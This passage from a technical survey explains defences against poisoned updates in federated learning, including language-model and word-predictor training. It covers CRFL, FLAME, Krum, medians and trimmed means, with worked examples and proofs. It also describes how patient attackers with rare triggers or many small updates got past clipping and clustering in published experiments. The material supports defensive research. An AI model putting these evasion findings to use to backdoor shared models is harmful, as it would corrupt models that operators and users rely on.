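Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $L$ bounds how much the gradient changes when the data change, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. In the default experiment on handwritten digits, one of 20 participants is an attacker. The attacker uses a scale factor of 10 and takes 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with 5% of its examples poisoned. This gives $a = 0.05 \times 10 \times 30 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00075$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, $L \approx 4.1$ and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the radius is about 1.3.

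The trigger in the experiment had a size of 0.1, well inside the radius of 1.3. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius covers a trigger that turns one black pixel white, but not one that turns two white. A second attacker would halve the radius, and a scale factor of 100 would instead cut it to 0.13.

CRFL's certificate covers a specific kind of poisoning and doesn't extend to Byzantine participants in general. The proof requires a convex loss, meaning an error surface with a single valley, so Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression and not neural networks. It also assumes that the attackers poison one round and train honestly afterwards. The value of $L$ used in the experiments covers changes to images but not to labels, although most backdoors rely on false labels. The certified radius also depends on the attacker's scale factor, which CRFL can't limit because it clips the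 averaged model and not the individual updates.

### Backdoors that fit under the limit

*Attack of the Tails* answered Sun and colleagues with the edge-case backdoors described earlier, whose rare triggers suit an attacker who has to work slowly. *Attack of the Tails* also gives a theoretical reason to expect that the necessary changes can be small. Suppose that altering each of $m$ inputs by less than $\epsilon$ is enough to make the model give the attacker's chosen answers. Then there is a way to change one layer's weights, by an amount of at most

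$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

that produces those answers on the unaltered inputs and leaves all other training examples unaffected. The number $\rho$ (the smallest singular value of the layer's inputs) is large when the examples look clearly different to the layer. If a backdoor input is almost identical to an ordinary one, the same construction needs a large change, which favours unusual inputs. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, so it is better as an explanation than as a prediction for real networks.

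The experiments covered five tasks. In one, 200 participants trained an image classifier, ten per round, and the attacker wanted it to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, 3,383 participants trained a digit classifier, and the attacker wanted it to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The other backdoors involved people in traditional Cretan dress, tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens. Attackers made up as little as 0.5 to 1% of the participants.

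In the tests of defences, an attacker took part once every ten rounds. Clipping slowed the backdoor but did not stop it, even when the attacker only poisoned its data and trained normally. Attackers who could also control their training kept their updates within the limits and got past every defence tested. Less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded if training continued long enough.

This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, whose limit of 3 stopped an attacker present in every round. *Attack of the Tails* used a stricter limit of 2 on its digit and image tasks. The most likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues gave honest participants correctly labelled examples of the targeted images. When *Attack of the Tails* gave honest participants some correctly labelled rare examples, the backdoor weakened on all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong when they held half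 of those examples. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different networks and the later one started from partly trained models. Clipping therefore looks much more effective against a single oversized update, as in Dao and colleagues' tests, than against a patient attacker with an unusual trigger.

Noise stopped the plane backdoor, but as the noise increased, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on images overall. A defence that suppresses rare data also harms honest people whose data is rare. Model size may matter too, because the same backdoor was easier to plant in wider networks than in narrow ones.

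Length is a poor guide for finding malicious updates among those within the limit. Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, point out that length and direction don't always clearly separate malicious updates from honest ones, and that choosing a detection threshold requires prior knowledge of the attacker.

### Combining clipping with clustering and noise

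FLAME combines three defences so that each can be weaker than it would need to be alone. The server compares the directions of all the updates, looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them, and discards everything outside it. Scaling up an update doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't help an attacker at this step. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them, and adds noise in proportion to that median.

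Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise each combination needed on the smart-home data, with 40 attackers among 100 participants. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy first, then ordinary accuracy.

| Noise level | Noise only | With clustering | With clustering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

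Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model, but with FLAME's other two steps in place, the smallest amount was enough. When attackers varied their poisoning to blend in with honest participants, clustering alone failed completely, while the full defence kept backdoor accuracy at 0%. Against a rare-input backdoor in an image classifier, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 42.8% to 4.0%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by five percentage points. It stopped working once attackers were in the majority.

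Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that enough noise makes a model free of backdoors, but it gives little assurance for neural networks, so the case for FLAME rests on its experiments. Part of the proof covers only linear models. The experiments also used values of $\varepsilon$ between 395 and 4,191, and even the lowest value allows one participant to multiply a probability by $e^{395}$, a bound too loose to exclude anything.

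One early report of an attack that defeated FLAME was mistaken. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the researchers had implemented only the clustering step, and they later corrected their paper. Fenaux and colleagues gave a more serious reply. They tested defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and an attacker who knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before submitting its own. One attacker defeated norm clipping with a backdoor accuracy of 90%, and they found no limit that prevented this and still let the model learn properly. Against FLAME, two attackers reached a backdoor accuracy of 56% and eight reached 98%, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 80%.

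They argue that clipping and clustering both work against updates that differ greatly from honest ones, so several attackers can get past these defenses by submitting updates that differ only slightly. They propose that the server train the averaged model further on a small clean dataset, which removes weakly planted backdoors. When they added this step to FLAME, using 2,000 clean images, none of their attacks succeeded.

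Attackers in a network of phones would not know every honest update, though those in an open language-model run might. The usefulness of a little extra training on clean data also depends on the setting. A keyboard company may not have clean data that represent its users. A language-model coordinator with a public dataset is more likely to have suitable data, but a backdoor survived clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a little extra training may not always be enough.

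## How do medians, trimmed means and Krum combine updates?

Clipping shortens a malicious update but leaves it in the average. Medians, trimmed means and Krum are instead designed to ignore updates that lie far from the rest. They differ in how much information about the attackers they need, how much computation they take, and how much of the honest participants' updates they discard.

A small example makes these methods easier to compare. Seven participants each submit an update for a single parameter ($n = 7$), and two of them are Byzantine ($f = 2$). The honest updates are 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.01. Both attackers send 50, which raises the mean of all seven updates to 15.0.

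### Median and trimmed mean

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed two rules that treat each parameter separately. They wanted rules that withstand Byzantine participants and still learn about as accurately as any method could under attack. Robustness alone wasn't enough because, as they point out, a server that always outputs zero is immune to attackers but learns nothing.

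The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the submitted values, one parameter at a time. If $u_{i,k}$ is entry $k$ of participant $i$'s update, then entry $k$ of the output is

$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(u_{1,k},\dots,u_{n,k})$$

In the example, the median is the fourth of the seven sorted values, 1.1. The median stays within the honest range as long as most participants are honest, as does the median length that FLAME uses as its clipping limit, but attackers can still shift it within that range. The median of the five honest values is 1.0. Two very high submissions move it to 1.1, and two very low ones would move it to 0.95.

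The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest, and averages the rest. Writing $u_{(i),k}$ for the $i$-th smallest value,

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(i),k}$$

With $b = 2$, the server drops 0.8, 0.95 and both 50s, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1. It has to cut from both ends because the attackers' values could be too high or too low. Setting $b = 0$ gives the plain average, and the largest possible $b$ gives the median.

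The median works for any $f$ below $n/2$, and the server doesn't need to know $f$. The trimmed mean needs $b$ to be at least $f$, so someone has to estimate the number of attackers. If the server in the example trims only one value from each end, one of the 50s stays in the average and the result is 10.85.

The median and trimmed mean need little computation. Plain averaging of $n$ updates with $d$ parameters each takes $O(nd)$ time, meaning that the time grows in proportion to $nd$. Sorting the values for every parameter takes $O(nd\log n)$ time, but methods that find the middle values without sorting everything reduce this to $O(nd)$.

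### Geometric median

The median of a set of numbers is also a point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median extends this property to whole updates:

$$g = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v-u_i\|$$

Squaring the distances in this formula would make the answer the plain average, because squaring gives distant points much more influence. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.1.

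Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied the geometric median, a much older statistical tool, to distributed training, mainly for federated learning. Their server divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Batching reduces random noise, but one attacker can spoil a whole batch, so more than half of the batches must be free of attackers. With 100 participants, ten attackers and 25 batches of four, at least 15 batches are clean. With ten batches, the attackers could spoil every one. The server therefore needs an upper limit on $f$ to choose the number of batches. Without batches, the server doesn't need to know $f$, and the geometric median works as long as attackers hold less than half of the total weight.

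No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it. Weiszfeld's algorithm repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, giving less weight to those far from the current estimate $v$:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i u_i}{\sum_i \beta_i},\qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{\max(\varepsilon,\ \|v-u_i\|)}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the estimate lands exactly on an update. Each pass costs $O(nd)$.

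A few passes may not be enough, and with so few, the starting point can matter as much as the rule. *FedSECA* (2024) used three when it tested this rule. In the example, three passes starting from the plain average give 7.8, 4.0 and 2.2, and the last is still more than twice the honest mean. Starting from zero, which means no change to the model, gives 1.38, 1.19 and 1.18.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted the geometric median to secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Each pass of the algorithm is a weighted average, which secure aggregation can compute. They report that the method uses three times as much communication as plain averaging. They apply it to the participants' models instead of their updates, but the exact result is equivalent because adding the shared model $G$ to every update adds $G$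 to the geometric median. The same is true of the other rules here.

The server can't check the weights $\beta_i$, because it never sees the updates. The method therefore protects against bad data and falsified updates only if the devices that send them follow the aggregation protocol. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that no method built from secure averages in this way can withstand fully Byzantine participants. This is a serious limitation, because someone who can replace a phone's training code can probably tamper with its aggregation code too.

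### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum so they could prove that stochastic gradient descent converges despite Byzantine participants. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. In the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), they describe it as, to their knowledge, the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training.

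A simpler rule picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This tolerates one attacker but not two. Suppose one attacker sends 50 and the other sends 9.175, which is then the average of all seven values. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the average, so the server picks 9.175. Another rule examines every group of $n-f$ updates and uses the most tightly packed one. This is more robust but too slow to be practical, because with 100 participants and 20 attackers there are about $5\times10^{20}$ groups.

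Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours. Let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, not counting $u_i$ itself. The score of participant $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2$$

and Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the participant with the smallest identifier. In the example, each update has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Score |
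|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.1525 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.0525 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.95 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0225 | **0.0425** |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| 50 (either attacker) | 50, 1.2, 1.1 | 0 + 2,381.44 + 2,391.21 | 4,772.65 |

Krum outputs 1.1. The two attackers send identical updates, but each attacker's score counts three neighbours, and two of those are honest updates whose distances make the score too high for Krum to select it. Krum requires $n > 2f+2$ so that the number of neighbours exceeds the number of attackers and every score includes at least one honest update. In the attack with 9.175, that update scores about 196, and Krum still picks 1.1.

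Krum and the median give the same result here partly by coincidence. The median is 1.1 because the attackers sent high values, and it would be 0.95 if they had sent −50. Krum gives 1.1 in both cases because no honest update has an attacker among its neighbours.

Krum calculates the distance between every pair of updates, so it takes $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ time. This is manageable with 20 participants. With 5,000 phones, there are about 12.5 million pairs, and calculating the distances takes roughly 2,500 times as much arithmetic as plain averaging.

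Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates with low scores instead of using only the one with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues first described it as running Krum $m$ times and removing the selected update each time, which takes $m$ times as much computation and requires $n-m$ to be greater than $2f+2$. They also suggested calculating the scores once and averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but left open whether this was provably robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this second version, with $m$ anywhere from 1 to $n-f$. In the example, $m = 5$ selects the five honest updates and gives their mean, 1.01.

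Bareilles and colleagues say that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and that theirs is the first proof of Multi-Krum's robustness. The claim to be first seems too strong, though their definition of robustness is new. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report released with the AggregaThor training system in 2019, had already proved a weaker form of resilience. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved another form for a slightly modified Multi-Krum, which gives each update $n-f-1$ neighbours instead of $n-f-2$. With this change, the rule tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$. The change can also affect the output. In the example, Krum picks 1.0 when it uses four neighbours instead of three.

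The table compares the rules. Its last row uses the modified neighbour count, which also gives 1.01.

| Rule | Output in the example | Attackers tolerated | Must the server know $f$? | Server's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.0 | none | no | $O(nd)$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | $f < n/2$ | no | $O(nd)$ to $O(nd\log n)$ |
| Trimmed mean ($b = 2$) | 1.1 | $f \le b < n/2$ | yes | $O(nd)$ to $O(nd\log n)$ |
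| Geometric median | 1.1 | $f < n/2$ | no | $O(nd)$ per pass |
| Krum | 1.1 | $f < (n-2)/2$ | yes | $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ |
| Multi-Krum ($m = 5$) | 1.01 | $f < n/2$ | yes | $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ |

Here, a rule tolerates attackers if they cannot move its output arbitrarily far from the honest updates. Rules that meet this definition can still differ in how close their output stays to those updates, and the theorems give different error bounds for different rules.

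### What changes with more than one parameter

Most of these rules give similar results when each update is a single number, but they can give completely different results when an update contains many numbers. Suppose three honest participants submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), perhaps because each has typed a different new word. The plain average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the model learns a little about each word.

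The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) because, for each parameter, two of the three participants submitted zero. The model therefore learns nothing, although every participant sent a nonzero update. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ gives the same result. Krum with $f = 0$ produces a three-way tie and outputs the first participant's update, so the model learns one word but not the other two. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average, because the three updates are equally far from that point.

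The rules differ in how they assign weights. The geometric median gives each participant one weight, which applies to every parameter in that participant's update, so related changes stay together. Krum gives all the weight to one participant, and Multi-Krum gives equal weight to $m$ participants. Coordinate-wise rules may take the first parameter from one participant and the second from another, which can separate changes that only work in combination.

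Treating parameters separately can also be an advantage. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that affects different parameters in different participants' updates. Suppose five participants all compute (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but a network fault changes a different entry of each update to 50. Every position still has four correct values, so the coordinate-wise median recovers the right update. Krum has to output one of the five submissions, and all five contain a 50. The paper proves that every rule that outputs a submitted vector has this weakness. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because by its definition all five participants are Byzantine.

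### The price when nobody attacks

A robust rule discards information even in rounds with no attacker, which may be most of them. One effect is extra noise. Honest updates differ partly by chance, because participants train on different random examples, and averaging cancels some of this randomness. If the chance errors are independent, the average of $m$ updates is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as noisy as the average of all $n$. With 100 participants, Krum's output ($m = 1$) is roughly ten times as noisy as the plain average, while Multi-Krum's with $m = 80$ is only about 12% noisier. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the median of 100 of them is about as accurate as the average of 64, which makes it about 25% noisier than the full average.

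*Supplementary proofs* also notes that Krum uses only one participant's update per step, which slows training most when nobody is Byzantine. A later rule that combines Krum-style selection with trimming slows training much less. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that this rule's slowdown depends on the share of honest participants, so it approaches the speed of averaging when almost everyone is honest. Krum's slowdown would be especially wasteful in an open language-model run, where participants contribute expensive computing time. With 20 participants, Krum would discard 95% of the updates computed in each round.

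Noise partly averages out over many rounds, but bias does not. Suppose the last two participants in the running example are honest and each submit 3.0 because their data differ from the others'. The mean of all seven honest updates is now 1.58. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum still give 1.1, and Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ gives 1.01. If the same two participants take part in every round, the model may never learn much from them.

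Rare words make the problem worse. In a model like the Reddit word predictor, if fewer than half of the participants in a round have used a word, most of them submit a zero update for its embedding, so the coordinate-wise median is also zero. A model trained this way would learn almost nothing about rare words. The same effect would stop a lone attacker from planting a backdoor in a rare word's embedding, so it is hard to remove the harm without also removing the protection.

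*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) explains that the geometric median and Krum can both fail when the data fall into distinct groups. The geometric median may be a compromise between groups that suits none of them, and Krum may switch from one group to another between rounds.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, measured how robust aggregation affects accuracy when nobody attacks. They trained a small network on simulated NASA data to predict how many flight cycles a jet engine had left before failure. Four participants represented different operators. Two had engines with one type of fault, and two had engines with two types. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean square) without an attack, averaged over five runs.

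| Aggregation rule | Error in cycles | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16.59 | 0.84 |
| Trimmed mean or median | 16.72 | 0.48 |
| Krum | 18.65 | 1.73 |

The trimmed mean and median barely increase the error here, and the difference from plain averaging is well within the variation between runs. Krum's error was 12% higher. It was also slightly higher than the average of 17.92 for operators who trained alone, so sharing updates through Krum may have been worse than not sharing them, but the variation is large enough that this comparison is only suggestive.

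Four participants are too few for a fair test of these rules. With four values, the median and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ are identical, because both average the two middle values. Krum with $f = 1$ gives each participant only one neighbour, and its guarantee requires at least five participants. With six participants, the trimmed mean again increased the error only slightly, to 16.65 from 16.50 for plain averaging.

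Krum's dependence on one participant also made its results unpredictable. In tests with a single untargeted attacker, four of the five runs ended with errors near 19 and one with an error near 41. Mitra and colleagues attribute the bad run to Krum's selection of an honest participant whose model fitted poorly, not to a malicious update. However, Krum was better at blocking a backdoor, which in the same study succeeded 95% of the time under plain averaging, 50% under the median and 6% under Krum.

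Heterogeneity can hurt Krum much more on other tasks. When Tripathi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images very unevenly among participants, Krum's mean accuracy was only 26–28%, below that of the coordinate-wise median. These figures are averaged over several attacks, so they don't show how much accuracy Krum would lose without an attack. The geometric median may lose less accuracy. Pillutla and colleagues report that it performed as well as plain averaging when few updates were corrupted, though it required three times as much communication.

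An operator who expects few attackers can reduce the loss of accuracy by choosing a smaller $f$. With $f = 0$, the trimmed mean with $b = f$ and Multi-Krum with $m = n-f$ both become the plain average. The median and the geometric median have no such setting, so they lose the same accuracy however much the operator trusts the participants.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes another way to recover discarded information. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the original example, the five honest values all become 1.01 and the two 50s become 20.66. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum then all output 1.01, exactly the mean of the honest values. The server has to calculate the distance between every pair of updates, so a fast rule like the median ends up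 needing about as much computation as Krum.

Mixing does not help the two honest participants who sent 3.0. Their updates become 1.86 and the other five become 1.01. The robust rules still output 1.01, as they would if the pair were attackers.

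## What do the theorems on robust aggregation guarantee?

Training can go wrong even if an aggregation rule gives a sensible output in every round, for instance if the rule's small errors all push the model in the same direction. The main theorems are therefore meant to connect the rule's behavior in one round to the final model.

### Krum's guarantee runs out near a good model

Blanchard and colleagues require two things of a rule. Its expected output must point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient $g$, and its random fluctuations must stay in proportion to those of honest gradients. Let $e$ be the typical distance between an honest participant's gradient and $g$. They prove that Krum meets both requirements if $n > 2f+2$ and

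$$\eta\, e < \|g\|,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

With 20 participants and two attackers, $\eta$ is about 7.1, so the true gradient has to be more than seven times as long as the typical honest error. Participants can reduce their error by using more examples per step, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of examples. If the error starts out as long as the gradient, they need batches about 50 times as large.

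The condition is easiest to meet early in training, when the gradient is large. Near a good model, the gradient shrinks toward zero, but the random error usually doesn't. So Blanchard and colleagues interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that the model reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat". Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to bias which update Krum selects.

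The factor of 7.1 is probably an overestimate. The same formula gives 6.3 with no attackers, so most of the factor seems to come from the proof rather than the attackers. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could reduce it.

### What attackers cost the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues asked how far the final model ends up from the best possible one when each participant has a limited amount of data. If each participant holds $q$ examples, their bound for the trimmed mean is, apart from constants and logarithms,

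$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}$$

The first term is the attackers' share multiplied by the uncertainty in one participant's data. The second is the ordinary uncertainty that remains after pooling everyone's data. The median has a third term, $1/q$.

Suppose 10% of participants are attackers and each participant has 10,000 examples. With 20 participants, the first term is 0.0010 and the second is 0.0022. With 2,000 participants, the second falls to 0.0002 but the first is still 0.0010. Adding participants reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the damage from attackers if their share stays the same.

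Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can remove either of these two terms. The first is unavoidable because honest participants' results vary by about $1/\sqrt{q}$ through chance alone. If the true answer shifted by a tenth of that amount, only a few percent of the submissions would look different, and attackers who make up 10% of participants could fake the difference. The trimmed mean avoids the median's extra term, which matters most when participants have little data. For phones with 100 examples each and 10% attackers, the extra term is 0.01, as large as the attackers' term.

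An experiment on handwritten digits is consistent with these guarantees. Yin and colleagues divided the images among 40 machines and gave 5% of the machines false labels. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that all honest data come from one distribution. The claim that its rate is the best possible also holds only for error surfaces shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. The formula above leaves out the number of parameters $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calculates that under a weaker assumption about the noise, the bound can be $\sqrt{d}$ times worse than the theoretical optimum. For a word predictor with 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$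 is about 3,200.

### One number for each rule

These two results are hard to compare because they measure different things under different assumptions. Allouah and colleagues proposed a common measure that makes no assumption about where the updates come from. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ participants,

$$\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2$$

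where $\bar u_S$ is the group's average. The squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' spread, so a smaller $\kappa$ is better. The condition has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

In the earlier example with seven participants, the median was 1.1, the five honest values had a mean of 1.01, and the other two participants sent 50. The squared distance between the median and the honest mean is 0.0081, and the spread of the honest values is 0.0184, a ratio of 0.44. But based on the seven values alone, the two 50s could be honest and the values 0.8 and 0.95 could come from attackers. The honest mean would then be 20.66, and the ratio would be 0.67.

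This second case is close to the worst that even a good rule must allow. Allouah and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ can never be less than $f/(n-2f)$, which is 2/3 here. With 20 participants and two attackers, this bound is 0.125, and the table gives the proved limits on $\kappa$ for each rule in that setting. The upper limits for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues, and both rules use the slightly larger neighbour count described earlier.

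| Rule ($n=20$, $f=2$) | $\kappa$ is at least | $\kappa$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum ($m=18$) | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 6.56 |
| Plain average | unlimited | unlimited |

By this measure, the trimmed mean is provably better than Krum and both medians, because its upper limit is below their lower limits. For example, suppose nine honest participants submit −1, nine submit +1, and two attackers also submit +1. The honest average is 0. Krum and both medians output +1, because the attackers give it a small majority even though their values look like honest ones. The trimmed mean outputs 0.125 and Multi-Krum 0.22.

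Bareilles and colleagues' proof for Multi-Krum has two steps. First, the updates that Multi-Krum selects have low scores, on average no more than twice the honest spread. Second, any update's nearest neighbours include at least $n-2f$ honest ones, so an update with a low score can't be far from the honest average. The resulting bound is

$$\kappa\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}$$

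With 20 participants and two attackers, the bound on $\kappa$ stays at 6.56 as long as Multi-Krum averages seven updates or fewer, then falls to 2.62 at 18 updates. This is consistent with practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum over Krum, but it doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, because the ranges for the two rules overlap. The bound is loose when attackers are rare. With $f=0$ and $m=n$, Multi-Krum is the plain average of honest updates and makes no error, but the bound on $\kappa$ is still 1.

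The earlier proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* used a cruder measure, the largest distance between any two honest updates. One unusual honest participant can make that distance very large, which weakens the guarantee for everyone.

### From one round to a whole run

Allouah and colleagues turn $\kappa$ into a limit on training error. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the honest participants' average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) in round $t$, and let $G$ bound the typical distance between one honest participant's gradient and $g_t$. In each round, the rule's output misses $g_t$ by at most $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. A suitably small step lowers the honest loss whenever $g_t$ is longer than this miss. Adding up the steps over $T$ rounds gives

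$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,\Delta}{T}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. Ten times as many rounds cut the second term to a tenth. The first term never shrinks. In the long run, the typical length of the honest gradient is therefore at most $0.92G$ with the trimmed mean, $2.25G$ with either median and $2.56G$ with Krum.

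The theorem applies to the single model that the server returns at the end, and its first term is $4\kappa G^2$. The last step of the printed proof treats the aggregated gradient and the honest gradient as equal, which they generally aren't. Allowing for the difference between them gives $9\kappa G^2$ instead, so the conclusion still holds, but with a larger constant.

A short gradient means the error surface is nearly flat where training stopped, but the error there may still be high. Ordinary training of neural networks has no better guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every participant computes one gradient on all of its data each round. Allouah and colleagues prove a version for small random batches, but it holds only on average and has a constant of 36. Neither version directly covers runs like Covenant-72B, whose participants take 30 steps between exchanges.

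### The floor set by heterogeneous data

If honest participants' data differ, no aggregation rule can bring the error to zero, because an attacker can pass for an unusual honest participant. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an argument they credit to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi.

Suppose 20 participants are choosing a single weight. The data favour 0 for 18 of them and 9 for the other two. If those two are attackers, the right answer is 0. But they could instead be honest participants with unusual data, while two of the 18 are attackers imitating the majority. The honest group would then have 16 participants at 0 and two at 9, so the right answer would be their average, 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The best it can do is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

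In general, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

For 20 participants and two attackers, this lower bound is about $0.031G^2$. More rounds, more computing power or a cleverer rule can't get below it. The trimmed mean's limit of $0.84G^2$ is 27 times as high. Allouah and colleagues call such rules optimal because the limit grows with the attackers' share at the same rate as the lower bound, but this doesn't rule out a much smaller constant.

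The floor disappears if all honest participants have the same data ($G=0$). This favours language-model runs in which each participant gets a random slice of one dataset. A keyboard company can't divide its data this way, because the differences between its users are part of what it wants the model to learn.

### Averaging before the robust rule

The damage depends on how much honest updates differ, so one remedy is to make them more alike before aggregating them. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the updates into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. The groups resemble Chen and colleagues' batches, except that the server redraws them each round. Averaging pairs roughly halves the spread. Larger groups reduce it further but, as with batches, attackers must not be able to spoil half of the groups. With 20 participants and two attackers, the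 largest safe group size is therefore four.

How much bucketing helps also depends on how participants happen to be grouped. If four honest participants submit 1, 1, −1 and −1, two of the three ways to pair them produce averages of 0 and 0. The third produces 1 and −1, which are as far apart as the original values. Allouah and colleagues argue that attackers can do the most damage in rounds with such unlucky groupings.

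Their own method, the nearest-neighbour mixing described earlier, avoids this lottery because it involves no random groups. They prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

Mixing lowers the proven limit for Krum from 6.1 to 0.57 when two of 200 participants are attackers, but raises it slightly, from 6.75 to 6.9, when two of 20 are. The proof therefore shows a gain for Krum only when attackers make up less than about 10% of participants.

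In experiments, mixing helped far more than the theorem predicts. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, on data that differed extremely from one participant to another. The table gives the highest accuracy each defence reached during training under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
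|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

The comparison comes from the inventors of mixing, so an independent test would be more convincing. It also shows that the proved values of $\kappa$ can be a poor guide to actual performance. For 17 participants and four attackers, the trimmed mean's upper limit on $\kappa$ is less than half the geometric median's, but its worst accuracy was 30 percentage points lower. The limit covers the worst possible updates, which may be very different from those in a particular run.

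### Arbitrary updates do more harm on new data

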